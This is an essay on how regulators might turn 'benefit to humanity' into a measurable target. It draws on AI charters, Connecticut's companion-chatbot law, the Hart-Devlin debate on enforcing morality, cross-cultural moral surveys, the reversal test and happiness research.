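# Defining what benefits humanity as a measurable target for regulators

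## What a measurable target for human benefit has to contain

A measurable target for human benefit is a standard that a public authority could use to decide whether a technology, a company or a policy has made people's lives better. The authority would have to promote or require that outcome, with consequences for whoever missed the target. Authorities already work with targets for narrower ends, such as limits on emissions or road accidents. Company charters and codes of ethics say that artificial intelligence (AI) should benefit humanity, mostly without explaining what benefit is or how anyone would recognise it. Work in three fields is relevant to setting such a target. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what makes a life go well, economists have more recently tried to measure it, and researchers in public administration have recorded what happens when officials attach rewards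 and penalties to a measurement.

### Often promised, rarely defined

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) made an early systematic count of what AI documents promise, covering 84 sets of principles and guidelines, 88 per cent of them released after 2016. Beneficence, the ethicists' word for doing good, appeared in 41, but few of those explained what the good was. The exceptions mentioned peace and happiness, human flourishing, economic prosperity and the augmentation of the human senses, which are quite different aims. The beneficiaries also varied. Some company documents named customers, while other documents named "society", "humanity", "all sentient creatures" or the planet. Avoiding harm was a more common theme, appearing in 60 documents.

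Two later texts suggest that lawmakers are giving targets legal force before defining them. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) found that the European Union's AI Act, as the Commission proposed it in 2021, required providers of high-risk systems to run risk-management processes but did not specify what level of risk was acceptable. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) uses the phrase "beneficial outcomes" in a section on checking AI models, but does not include it among the five terms defined at the start of that section.

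OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, also has a mission that leaves benefit undefined. Its Charter commits it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but the closest it comes to defining benefit is a promise to use the company's influence for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The Charter does give a numerical threshold for when to help a competitor. OpenAI says it would typically stop competing with a safety-minded rival, and start helping, once that rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

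The wording matters because a legal duty depends on it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the for-profit arm is now a public benefit corporation, a type of company "required to advance its stated mission". A court might therefore someday have to decide what the mission means.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it, sued the company and its leaders, accusing them of betraying its founding purpose. *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an advisory jury found he had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. The jurors never reached the central allegation that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned the mission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026). Even a ruling on the merits might not have defined "benefits",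 because Musk alleged breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a court can probably decide whether someone diverted a charity's assets without deciding what makes humanity better off.

### The six parts of a target

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to approve an AI companion: a chatbot that gives human-like replies and keeps up a relationship with its user over many conversations. The law tells the regulator to approve the product only if it benefits people. To turn that sentence into a decision, the regulator has to settle six things. (The figures that follow are invented.)

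A measurable target for human benefit needs a conception of benefit, meaning an account of what makes people's lives or the world better. A regulator might choose people's own judgement of how their lives are going, or it might choose pleasure or friendship. A different choice would change the rest of the target.

The target then needs indicators, which are observable quantities that show how far the conception is realised. Here the regulator might use life satisfaction, a person's rating of their life as a whole from 0 to 10. It has the company admit 1,000 applicants by lottery and keep another 1,000 on a waiting list, then asks both groups for their rating at the start and after six months. The company would rather report minutes of use per day, which it already has. Minutes of use are a proxy, an indicator that stands in for the thing that matters but can change independently of it. For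 example, people may well talk to the app more because they have become lonelier.

The third part is an aggregation rule, which combines many people's scores into one judgement. The same data can pass under one rule and fail under another. Suppose that, compared with the waiting list, 900 users gain 0.2 points on average and 100 users, most of them already isolated, lose a full point each. Simple addition gives 180 points gained and 100 lost, a net gain of 80, or 0.08 per user, so the app passes. If the regulator counts each lost point twice, on the view that harming people is worse than failing to help them, the result is a net loss of 20 points and the app fails. It also fails under a rule that no sizeable group may lose more than half a point.

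The regulator then needs a threshold, or at least a direction in which the number should move. This part has to include a burden of proof. If individual changes in life satisfaction have a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 1,000 is about 0.18 points. The estimated gain of 0.08 could then reflect a true effect anywhere from a loss of 0.10 to a gain of 0.26. The company has failed if it must show that the product helps, but it has succeeded if the regulator approves any product not shown to hurt. Shrinking the margin to 0.08 would take about 4,800 people in each group, and someone would have to fund the larger study.

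A target also needs someone who is answerable for the result and faces consequences for missing it; otherwise it is only a statistic. For example, a company might lose its approval or have to redesign its product for the users it made worse off. The regulator can have a duty too, such as publishing its reasons when it approves a product that missed the threshold.

Finally, the target needs a procedure for revision. The regulator may discover that the app has begun coaxing users into giving high ratings. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people are rewarded for moving it. Or the public may come to think that the conception of benefit was itself wrong. If nobody could then amend the target, the result would be a small case of value lock-in, the entrenchment of one set of values beyond correction. The procedure has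 to name who may change which part, on what evidence and after hearing whom. Private bodies manage this informally. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI says it "rephrased" its mission to the present wording. A regulator could hardly be so informal in changing a rule that decides who may sell what.

Of the items on this list, OpenAI's mission has a direction, a beneficiary and, since the company changed its corporate form, something like a duty. It has no indicator, and only the word "all" suggests an aggregation rule.

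### Limiting harm and requiring benefit

Real legislation on companions differs considerably from the invented case. From January 2027, the Connecticut act will require operators to detect when users express suicidal intent, refer them to help, and stop the companion from claiming to be human. If a reasonable person might think the companion is human, the operator must display a permanent notice that it is not, or repeat a reminder at least every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Operators may not offer minors a companion capable of encouraging self-harm or discouraging them from seeking help, as the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) explains. The state attorney general enforces these requirements under the law on unfair trade practices.

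These harm rules list what an operator must prevent and leave the rest to the operator and its customers. An app could comply with all of them without benefiting anyone. A benefit rule would require the operator to show that users' lives had improved.

Legislators have practical reasons to prefer harm rules. People who disagree about the good life still agree that death and injury are bad, and both can be counted. Elsewhere, the same act defines "catastrophic risk" as, roughly, a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. No one has produced a comparable figure for a large benefit. But harm rules also depend on a conception of benefit, because harming people means making them worse off, which requires some account of what makes a life better or worse. Rules on death and injury can leave that account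 unstated only because nearly every account treats both as bad. People disagree again when the alleged harm is loneliness, or a habit of preferring a machine to one's friends.

A separate distinction concerns what the rule prescribes. Traditional regulation prescribes methods, such as installing a particular device or printing a particular warning. Performance-based regulation prescribes a result and lets the firm choose the method. Management-based regulation falls between the two and requires a firm to assess its own risks and write its own plan for handling them. Hadfield and Clark put nearly all AI regulation up to 2023 in this class. The two distinctions are independent, as four possible rules for the companion app show.

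| | Prescribes a method | Prescribes an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Limits harm | Remind users that they are talking to a machine | Keep self-harm among users below a stated rate |
| Requires benefit | Build in prompts to contact friends | Raise users' life satisfaction by a stated amount |

The bottom right-hand cell is the hardest to fill because it needs all six parts. A method rule lets the regulator skip the measurement, but the regulator then has to assume that the method works.

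Hadfield and Clark think the emphasis on harm has distorted governments' response to AI. Governments treat AI as a product with dangers to remove, they argue, when it also disrupts the rules societies use to pursue positive goals. Their example is health care, where licensing, drug approval and liability law together serve good diagnosis, reasonable cost, patients' dignity and equal access. A regulator that only checked whether a diagnostic system injured anyone would overlook most of these goals.

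### Why someone has to state the outcome

Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators to devise ways of achieving them. The outcomes would be either metrics, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as public confidence in road safety. Every company in the field would have to buy the services of one licensed regulator, but could switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because any that missed the government's outcomes would lose its licence.

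The scheme depends on that last condition. Without the stated outcome, companies have an incentive to choose whichever regulator demands least, and competition drives standards down. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash, private intermediaries that had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors.

Another argument concerns legitimacy. How to trade off innovation against social stability, for example, is a choice of values, and Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that only a government accountable to citizens can make it for everyone. A private body that sets a standard represents its members. Freedman heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes such legislation, and so has a stake in the matter, but the argument does not depend on the merits of private regulators. It applies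 equally to a state agency that lets an industry committee write its definitions.

Connecticut has now created a small version of the scheme. A pilot programme running to June 2030 will let the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five independent verification organisations to assess AI models. Under the text that the Connecticut General Assembly passed, each applicant proposes the risks it will check, its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, metrics to determine whether that level produces "beneficial outcomes", and target levels for those metrics. The department can reject an applicant, but applicants propose the outcomes, which Hadfield and Clark would have the state set. The approved organisations could therefore each define benefit differently.

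AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises a different objection, that under most such schemes developers choose and pay their verifiers, who then have a financial motive to be lenient. The essay proposes that developers carry liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own capital on the assessment. This might well make assessments of harm more accurate, but it offers little towards a benefit target, because insurers pay out for losses and don't sell policies against a product's failure to improve anyone's life.

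### Three theories of well-being

Anyone who states the outcome has to start from a conception of benefit. Philosophers usually sort conceptions of what benefits an individual into three families. To compare them, consider one user of the companion app, a widower who talks to it every evening. He enjoys the conversations, half believes that the program cares about him, and has stopped visiting his brother.

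Hedonism is the view that well-being consists of pleasure, meaning any experience that feels good, and the absence of suffering. The widower is better off if his evenings, and the rest of his life, feel better than they otherwise would have. His false belief counts against the app only if it leads to pain later. The natural indicator is people's reports of how they feel, ideally collected at many moments.

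Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The desire has to actually come true, and feeling that it has is not enough. If the widower wants someone to care about him and the program does not, he lacks something he wants, however content he feels. Economists often infer desires from choices, and by that test his returning to the app every day counts in its favour. But a product can create the desire it satisfies, so many defenders of the theory count only the desires a person would have if well informed.

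An objective-list theory names several things, typically including friendship, knowledge, health and achievement, that are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Under such a theory, the widower is worse off without the visits to his brother even if he never misses them. The regulator needs an indicator for each item on the list and must then weigh the items against one another. The regulator must also answer the objection that officials have no right to tell a contented man that his life is going badly.

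The 0-to-10 rating from the invented trial does not clearly match any one of the three theories. A person might base the answer on mood, on ambitions fulfilled or on a private list of what matters, and a regulator cannot tell which from the number. This lets the regulator avoid choosing a theory, but it is a weakness if the three would have led to different conclusions about the app.

### Benefit, sales and alignment

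Sales are an unreliable measure of human benefit, though a tempting one because companies already pursue them. One document that Jobin and colleagues reviewed proposed to prove beneficence through customer demand. *AI Benefits Post 1*, which O'Keefe wrote while working at OpenAI, gives reasons to doubt that proof. It defines AI benefits as applications of AI that are good for humanity, and concentrates on those that profit-seeking firms would not supply anyway. Some benefits, such as those from work against climate change, reach people who never pay. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, so a product that rich customers prize may add far less to human happiness than one for poor customers who can pay little for it. Buyers can also misjudge what is good for them.

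O'Keefe takes what markets would deliver as the baseline and counts only benefits beyond it. This suits a donor or a company deciding where extra effort would make a difference. A regulator deciding whether to approve a product should instead compare the world with the product to the world without it, and count all the benefits, including those that customers pay for.

The other substitute is alignment, which means that an AI system does what someone wants or values. O'Keefe treats it as distinct from benefit. A companion aligned with its operator keeps subscribers paying. One aligned with the widower's instructions talks to him until two in the morning if he asks. Even a companion aligned with his real interests, which might nudge him towards his brother, serves one man and could disregard effects on everyone else. Only alignment with correct moral values would guarantee benefit, and it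 would do so by definition, so the regulator would still have to determine what those values are. A badly aligned system can also do good by accident or under supervision. A certificate of alignment would therefore show whose wishes a system follows, but not whether following them helps.

### Who counts as humanity

The phrase "all of humanity" can mean that every person gains or that people gain on the whole. On the strict reading, the companion app fails because 100 users lost a point, and it would fail even if only one had. Almost no policy passes that test. On the loose reading, some people's gains can offset other people's losses without limit. A usable target has to fall between the two, with an aggregation rule that sets how much gains can offset losses.

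A regulator's jurisdiction also limits whom it protects. The Connecticut act protects a "user", defined as an individual who uses a companion for personal purposes within the state. That definition excludes the widower's brother, who has lost a visitor, and a user in Lagos. The drafting of AI principles has also been geographically uneven. The United States and the United Kingdom issued more than a third of the documents in the review by Jobin and colleagues, and no African or South American country was represented except through international bodies. A national regulator that adopts "humanity" as its beneficiary takes on responsibility for people who did not elect it and do not answer its surveys.

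Future people raise a harder problem because they cannot rate their lives today and may greatly outnumber those now alive. Policy also affects which of them will exist. If companion products led fewer people to form couples, some children would never be born, and a regulator could not compare their lives with and without the product. A regulator can avoid part of the difficulty by protecting conditions that almost any future person would need, such as a habitable climate and working institutions. Measuring these conditions would show what opportunities future people will have, but little about how well their lives will go.

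Taken literally, "humanity" leaves out animals, and it would leave out AI systems if any of them turned out to be sentient. Under hedonism, suffering is bad whoever undergoes it, so there is no reason for the exclusion. Desire theories apply to any creature that wants things. An objective list that includes friendship and knowledge fits hens less well, so they would need a separate list. To include animals, the regulator would have to replace the 0-to-10 question with behavioural or physiological signs of welfare, and would need a rate for converting those signs into human life-satisfaction points.

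## Preserving current morality

On the most cautious conception of benefit, a regulator should protect the moral norms that people already hold. A technology passes if it does not erode promise-keeping, family duties, honest dealing and the other working rules of a society. This approach is attractive because the regulator does not need a theory of well-being. People already know the norms because they live by them. Most of the public shares them, so an official who enforces them is not imposing a private philosophy. Long use has also tested them, since a rule that has lasted for generations probably solves some problem, even if nobody can now say which one.

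In the case of the widower and his companion app, a regulator who protects current morality could start from the widely held norm that brothers owe each other some attention, and count that norm's decline among users against the product.

### Why a society might need a common morality

The best-known defence of the view is *The Enforcement of Morals* (Devlin, 1959), a lecture by an English judge. Devlin disagreed with the Wolfenden Committee, which had advised the British government to decriminalise homosexual acts between consenting adults in private, arguing that some private morality and immorality is "not the law's business".

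Devlin defined a society as people who share ideas about politics and about how to live, and he thought they would drift apart if they lost all basic agreement on good and evil. He gave the example of monogamy, which the English adopted because it was Christian. It binds an English atheist because it has become part of "the house in which we live", and nobody could remove it without bringing the house down. He then drew an analogy with treason. A society may use the law to protect its government because it could not exist without one, so if it also could not exist without a recognised morality, it may use the law to protect that too.

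Devlin thought English law already worked this way. A murderer cannot use the victim's consent as a defence, and Devlin thought the only explanation was that the law protects the sanctity of life as a principle, as well as the person.

This argument requires only that the society be built on monogamy, not that monogamy be the best arrangement, and a regulator can establish whether it is built on monogamy without doing any moral philosophy. Devlin was less severe than his analogy with treason suggests. He wanted as much individual freedom as the society could bear, and he wanted the law to be slow to act on new moral questions because the limits of tolerance shift. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Limits of Law*, he did not think that feeling against consensual homosexual sex in his own day was widespread or intense enough to make it intolerable, but he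 did think that feeling against cruelty to animals was.

### Hart's reply

In *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), excerpted in Burra's university course reader *HUL 360* (2018), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart revived the nineteenth-century utilitarians' distinction between positive and critical morality. Positive morality is the morality a social group actually accepts and shares. Critical morality consists of the general principles people use to judge social institutions, including positive morality. Whether the law should enforce positive morality is a question for critical morality, so showing that most people favour enforcement does not answer it. For example, some societies have condemned association between white and Black people as immoral and punished it by law, but this does not show that they were right to do so.

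A regulator could therefore learn from a survey that the public holds a norm, but would need a further premise to conclude that the norm should be protected. Devlin's premise was that a society may do whatever its survival requires. Hart thought this was too broad, because if a society existed mainly to persecute a minority, its collapse might be better than its continuation.

Hart also thought that Devlin's conclusion did not follow from his premise. A society does need some shared morality, because it could not last without norms against killing, theft and dishonesty. But Devlin treated all morality as one seamless web, so that anyone who broke with sexual convention was likely to break with the rest. His only evidence was a vague appeal to history, and Hart thought the claim deserved no more credit than the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. Hart also argued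 that the law may reject consent as a defence to murder in order to protect people against themselves, as it does when it restricts the sale of drugs.

Hart suspected that Devlin was relying on a confusion instead of evidence. Devlin seemed to move from the claim that every society needs some morality to the claim that a society is identical with its current morality. Under the second claim, any moral change destroys the society by definition. Hart instead compared such a change to a peaceful constitutional amendment, which the society survives and may benefit from.

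England and Wales decriminalised private homosexual acts in 1967, and no collapse followed. A defender of Devlin could answer that the damage is slow, but would then have to say which indicator would reveal it. They could also answer that the England of 1959 has gone, but this relies on the definition of collapse that Hart objected to. Legal theorists still disagree about who won. Lacey (2022) recounts in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited* that most of them in the mid-1960s thought Hart had won outright, but well over half the contributors to a law journal's anniversary issue in 2013 thought Devlin had the better of the argument.

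Hart separated Devlin's claim from a more extreme one, which he called the "conservative thesis" (The Victorian Web, *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis*). It holds that preserving a society's morality is valuable even if change would harm no one. Hart objected that this would protect any morality from change, "however repressive or barbarous". A conservative can avoid the objection by protecting only what is good.

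### Cohen's case for keeping what is valuable

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, argued for that restriction. He was a socialist and did not want to conserve injustice. He defended a bias towards keeping existing valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Suppose a town's old library is worth 10 on some scale and its replacement would be worth 12. Cohen would keep the old library, whereas someone who maximises value would demolish it. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* calls this bias "non-absolute", so he might well give way if the replacement were worth 50.

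Two ways of valuing things support the bias. A person can value something as the particular thing it is, and not merely for an amount of value that something else could also provide. A person can also value something because of their relationship to it, as people value their own friends without ranking them against strangers. Cohen added briefly that people have to accept some things as given rather than treat everything as something to improve. Applied to norms, the argument would protect, for example, a village custom of cooking for bereaved neighbours, even if a counselling service would comfort them slightly better.

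Other philosophers accept many of these judgements but explain them differently, and a regulator's job would change with the explanation. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who maximises value can count a thing's history as part of its value. A custom's age then adds to its value, but enough benefit on the other side can still outweigh it. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from the psychological claim that people become attached to the things that make up their lives and that breaking an attachment hurts. This explanation is the easiest to measure, because a regulator can ask people what they are attached to, but the protection would presumably lapse once nobody cared. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) finds four answers in Cohen to why existing valuable things deserve protection, rejects three,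 and develops the remaining one into a modest proposal that certain features of a thing directly warrant conserving it.

All these versions protect only some norms. A caste rule, for example, has no claim to protection just because it is old. The regulator has to decide which norms are valuable before conserving any, and cannot do so by checking what people currently accept. Cohen's argument therefore gives a reason for caution in replacing good norms, but the regulator still has to judge which norms are good, which relying on current morality was supposed to make unnecessary.

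### How to measure what people accept

Devlin's indicator of society's moral judgement was whatever twelve people drawn at random could be expected to agree on unanimously after discussion. He did not think a majority was enough. He never proposed to convene the twelve, so judges and legislators had to imagine what they would decide. Researchers have since built instruments for asking real people what they believe, or at least for consulting records of what real people believed.

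The World Values Survey has interviewed national samples since 1981, in waves about five years apart. Among other questions, interviewers ask how justifiable acts such as taking a bribe, divorce and homosexuality are, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, used three waves covering 65 societies and about three quarters of the world's people. They found that values shifted greatly as countries grew richer, but that differences lasted between societies such as the historically Protestant, Orthodox and Islamic ones. Broadly, people in most countries condemn bribery but disagree widely about sex and religion. The survey is the nearest thing a regulator has to a repeated measurement of positive morality, although a score of 7 may not mean quite the same in different languages.

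*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza, Kim and colleagues, 2018) covered one narrow problem in great detail. Visitors to an online game chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. The game varied nine features of the dilemma, including the number of people and their age, sex and social status. It gathered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players tended to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied, and the preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries. The players were self-selected and disproportionately young, male and educated.

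Even a perfect sample would not have shown a regulator whether the players were right. A German government commission had already ruled in 2017 that a car facing an unavoidable accident must not choose between people by personal features such as age, and the players disagreed.

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for agreement across a wider range of cultures. Their theory is that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and it predicts that seven kinds of cooperative behaviour will count as good everywhere. They tested this on descriptions by anthropologists and other observers of 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's cultural regions. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of material written about it, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. They extracted 3,460 paragraphs on ethics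 and norms and recorded whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad.

Of 962 such judgements, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it displayed dominance, although seven other paragraphs showed them approving of respect for property. Some rules appeared more often than others.

| Rule | Societies where it appeared, out of 60 |
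|---|---|
| Respect others' property | 54 |
| Help your family | 47 |
| Help your group | 44 |
| Return favours and injuries | 43 |
| Defer to superiors | 35 |
| Be brave | 32 |
| Divide disputed resources | 9 |

No society in the sample condemned any of the seven behaviours, but the average society had a record of only 4.4 of them. This supports a weaker claim than Curry's statement, quoted in the University of Oxford press release *Seven moral rules found all around the world*, that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code". Gaps in the archive probably explain much of the low average, since societies with more paragraphs showed more rules. The low figure for dividing resources also reflects strict coding, which excluded general praise for sharing.

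The bigger limitation for a regulator is that Curry and colleagues recorded only whether a norm was present. They could not measure how strongly people held it or what people did when two norms conflicted. Their impression was that societies ranked the same norms differently, with some putting family before group and others doing the opposite. Societies that agreed on respecting property also differed over who could own what, and some allowed people to be owned. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom wrote that people everywhere moralise about many things besides cooperation, including sex and the treatment of the dead. The sources are also old, spanning three centuries with a median publication date of 1967, so they are better evidence that the seven norms last than that people hold them today.

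### Human rights law as a written version

A regulator might prefer a legal text to a survey, and human rights law looks like a codified version of current morality. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Later treaties made much of it legally binding, and courts have spent decades interpreting the wording. In a 1947 statement quoted by Curry and colleagues, the executive board of the American Anthropological Association warned that what one society considers a human right, another may consider antisocial.

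The declaration did not simply record public opinion, though. Its sixteenth article gives adults the right to marry "without any limitation due to race, nationality or religion", and the United States voted for it. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* reports that when pollsters first asked Americans about marriages between Black and white people, ten years after that vote, 4 per cent approved. On this point the declaration was critical morality, written by delegates, and it conflicted with the positive morality of at least one country that endorsed it. This makes human rights law more useful to a regulator, but a regulator who relies on it is no longer deferring to what the public currently believes.

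### What counts as current

Current morality could mean what people say, what they do, or what they would say after thinking it over. Even what people say depends on which question they are asked. In 1965 Gallup asked Americans whether marriage between the races should be a crime, and in 1968 whether they personally approved of it. The answers seemed to contradict each other because some people disapproved of such marriages without wanting to prosecute the couple. A regulator who asked only about approval would have overstated support for a ban.

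People can also say one thing and choose another. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) found that most participants approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but would themselves prefer to ride in a car that protected its passengers at all costs. Devlin's jurors were to reach their view after discussion, which might move them far from their first answers. A regulator can approximate this by briefing a random sample of citizens, letting them argue, and polling them before and after. The result then depends partly on the briefing, which most of the public will not have received.

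The larger problem is that moral views change over time. Gallup found that approval of interracial marriage in the United States rose from 4 per cent in 1958 to 36 per cent in 1978, 64 per cent in 1997, 87 per cent in 2013 and 94 per cent in 2021. The change took less than a lifetime. A regulator that protected any norm from which fewer than one person in ten dissented would have protected the norm against interracial marriage in 1958 and the norm accepting it in 2021.

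Opinion on same-sex marriage changed faster, then partly reversed. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) puts support for legal recognition at 27 per cent in 1996, 71 per cent in 2022 and 65 per cent in May 2026. Most of the recent fall occurred among Republicans. Their support dropped from 55 to 37 per cent while support among Democrats stayed at 87 per cent, so neither party is close to the national figure.

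A defender can reply that Americans already believed in fairness and the freedom to choose a spouse, and that many changed their views on marriage because they saw that those views conflicted with these beliefs. On this view, people can correct current morality using values they already hold, and a sensible regulator updates the target as opinion changes. Devlin could have agreed, since he expected the limits of tolerance to shift. But a regulator who follows the polls would also have had to follow the decline in support after 2022. To call the earlier rise a correction and the decline a lapse, the regulator needs a standard that the polls do not supply. Current opinion is also an unsafe target if the philosopher Evan Williams is right that every generation, including this one, is probably committing some grave wrong it has not noticed. And if the product under review is a chatbot that talks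 to millions of people, it may be changing the opinions that the regulator is measuring.

### The reversal test

People may also favour present norms just because they are present. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call an irrational preference of this kind status quo bias, and describe several experiments that suggest it is common. In one, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered to swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had, although chance alone should have left about half with the gift they liked less. In another, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of those with reliable supply and 58 per cent of those with unreliable supply preferred what they already had. Fewer than 6 per cent of each group chose what the other group was used to.

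Their test for the bias applies to anything that can increase or decrease. Suppose people in some country think adult children should spend two hours a week with an elderly parent, and companion apps for old people would reduce this expectation to one hour. The regulator thinks the change would be bad overall. The test then runs as follows.

1. Consider the opposite change, an expectation of three hours.
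2. If that seems good, there is no sign of bias, but the regulator now has a reason to raise the norm as well as to protect it.
3. If that seems bad too, the regulator is claiming that two hours is better than anything nearby, and has to explain why.
4. If no good explanation turns up, suspect status quo bias.

The burden of proof falls on the regulator because only a few of a quantity's possible values can be better than the values just above and just below them. It would be a coincidence if the present value were one of those few.

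Bostrom and Ord, writing about genetic enhancement of intelligence, discuss several ways to meet the burden. One is adaptation. Evolution has probably produced a good ratio of heart size to body size, and a defender of current morality would say that long use has produced good norms in the same way. But a taste for sugar that helped people survive when food was scarce now makes them ill, and a norm about visiting parents may date from a time when parents died at 60 and lived next door. Another is the disruption of changing, since people have arranged their jobs and houses around the present norm of two hours. That disruption happens only once, however, while a better norm would go on producing benefits. A third is risk, which counts in favour of the present norm only if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains.

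A second version of the test, the double reversal test, addresses disputes about transition costs. For example, longer working hours might be about to cut visits from two hours to one when the government introduces free rail travel, which keeps them at two. If working hours fell again years later, visits would rise to three hours unless the government withdrew the free travel. If nobody would withdraw it just to hold visits at two hours, then three hours is worth having even after the cost of the transition, and the earlier attachment to two looks like bias.

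Clarke (2016) argues that the test needs modifying, that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought. Many norms, such as who may marry whom, are hard to place on a scale. The test is also weak against Cohen's position, because he never claimed that existing things are the best available. He can admit that three hours would be better and still decline to give up an existing good for it. The test is strongest against the claim that current norms must be about right because long use has tested them. Anyone who claims this must show, for each norm, that the conditions in which it was tested still hold.

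### Keeping a small core

In response, a defender can give up most of the list and have the regulator protect only the few norms that nearly every society has held for a long time, letting the rest change. Hart conceded the basis for such a core when he agreed that no society could exist without a morality that supports the law against injuring others. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who advises the British government, similarly suggested that AI systems should embody values that different societies share, without imposing any one ethical tradition (interview in Shao, 2026, *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*).

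Shifts in the polls are less of a problem for the core, because a taboo that disappears within a lifetime was never part of it. Parts of the core can also pass the reversal test. If asked why people should not tolerate a little more murder, or a little less, a regulator can answer that tolerating less would be better and that this is already the aim of the norm.

Choosing the core is hard. The seven rules that Curry and colleagues studied are the best-documented candidates, but their definitions include taking revenge for an injury, obeying those of higher rank and favouring one's own group. The last fits poorly with a mission to benefit all of humanity. A regulator who kept "help your family" and dropped revenge would be choosing between equally well-documented norms for some reason other than how widely people share them.

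The core does apply to the widower, since it includes helping family and he has neglected his brother. But it doesn't measure improvement. A companion app that left every core norm intact and helped no one would score the same as a drug that left them intact and cured dementia. To tell the two apart, the regulator needs to measure how much people's lives have improved.

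## Maximising happiness

Happiness is the oldest proposed measure of how much people's lives have improved. On this view, a technology is good to the extent that it makes people's lives feel better to them, and the best policy produces the most total happiness. A companion app is beneficial if it leaves people happier overall, counting both its users and the relatives they neglect.

### From Bentham to Layard

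In the early eighteenth century the philosopher Francis Hutcheson taught that the right action is the one that produces the greatest happiness for the greatest number. Jeremy Bentham later built a theory of law and morals on this idea, arguing that people should judge every action by its effect on everyone's happiness, counting each person equally. *The Case for Wellbeing*, by the economists Layard and De Neve (2023), presents the modern form of the argument. Richard Layard has long urged governments to adopt happiness as their goal.

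Layard and De Neve argue that happiness is the ultimate good and that other things are good because they contribute to it. If someone asks why health is good, one can answer that illness makes people feel awful, and similar answers are available for income, freedom and respect. But if someone asks why it matters how people feel, there is no further reason to give, and Layard and De Neve think that none is needed. This argument makes it plausible that happiness is good in itself, but not that it is the only such good. Someone who values friendship or knowledge for its own sake would say that it needs no further reason either.

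A second argument is that officials need a common unit to choose between policies when, for example, one is better for health and another for schooling. A weighted index would provide one, but someone must choose the weights, and Layard and De Neve think only a single underlying objective can determine them. If that objective is happiness, each is weighted by how much happiness it produces. A legislature could also set the weights by vote, and its choices could be just as consistent. But it would still have to explain why it gave health, say, twice the weight of schooling, whereas an economist with good happiness data could point to an estimate.

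Maximising happiness requires comparing one person's happiness with another's, which most economists stopped attempting for much of the twentieth century. In 1932 Lionel Robbins argued that such comparisons were impossible. On his view, economists could not say whether it was better for two people to have $50,000 each or for one to have $20,000 and the other $80,000. John Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could have compensated the losers, even if they never did. That made it respectable to add up everybody's dollars and treat national income as a measure of welfare. In 1974 Richard Easterlin used surveys to show that Americans had become no happier since the Second World War despite enormous economic growth. From the 1980s the psychologist Ed Diener and others showed that such surveys could be made reliable enough to study what causes happiness.

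Measuring happiness can change a conclusion about policy. *High and Rising Life-Satisfaction Levels Among Those With University Degrees* (Clark, Cotofan and Oswald, 2026) covers about 40,000 people in the UK, followed for an average of 15 years each. It finds that graduates' wage advantage shrank over the past few decades, while their advantage in life satisfaction grew. Graduates differ from other people in many ways, so their degrees may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a minister who looked only at wages would have concluded that degrees were becoming a worse investment.

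### Momentary feeling and life satisfaction

Happiness can mean how someone feels at the moment or how they judge their life as a whole. Researchers use different instruments to measure each.

The most direct way to measure momentary feeling is experience sampling, in which a device prompts people during the day to report how they feel right then, but this is hard to keep up for long. The day reconstruction method is less intrusive. Participants divide the previous day into episodes and record what they were doing, whom they were with and how they felt. A team led by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman used this method with about 900 women in Texas, who rated their positive and negative feelings from 0 to 6. The team then subtracted the negative ratings from the positive ones.

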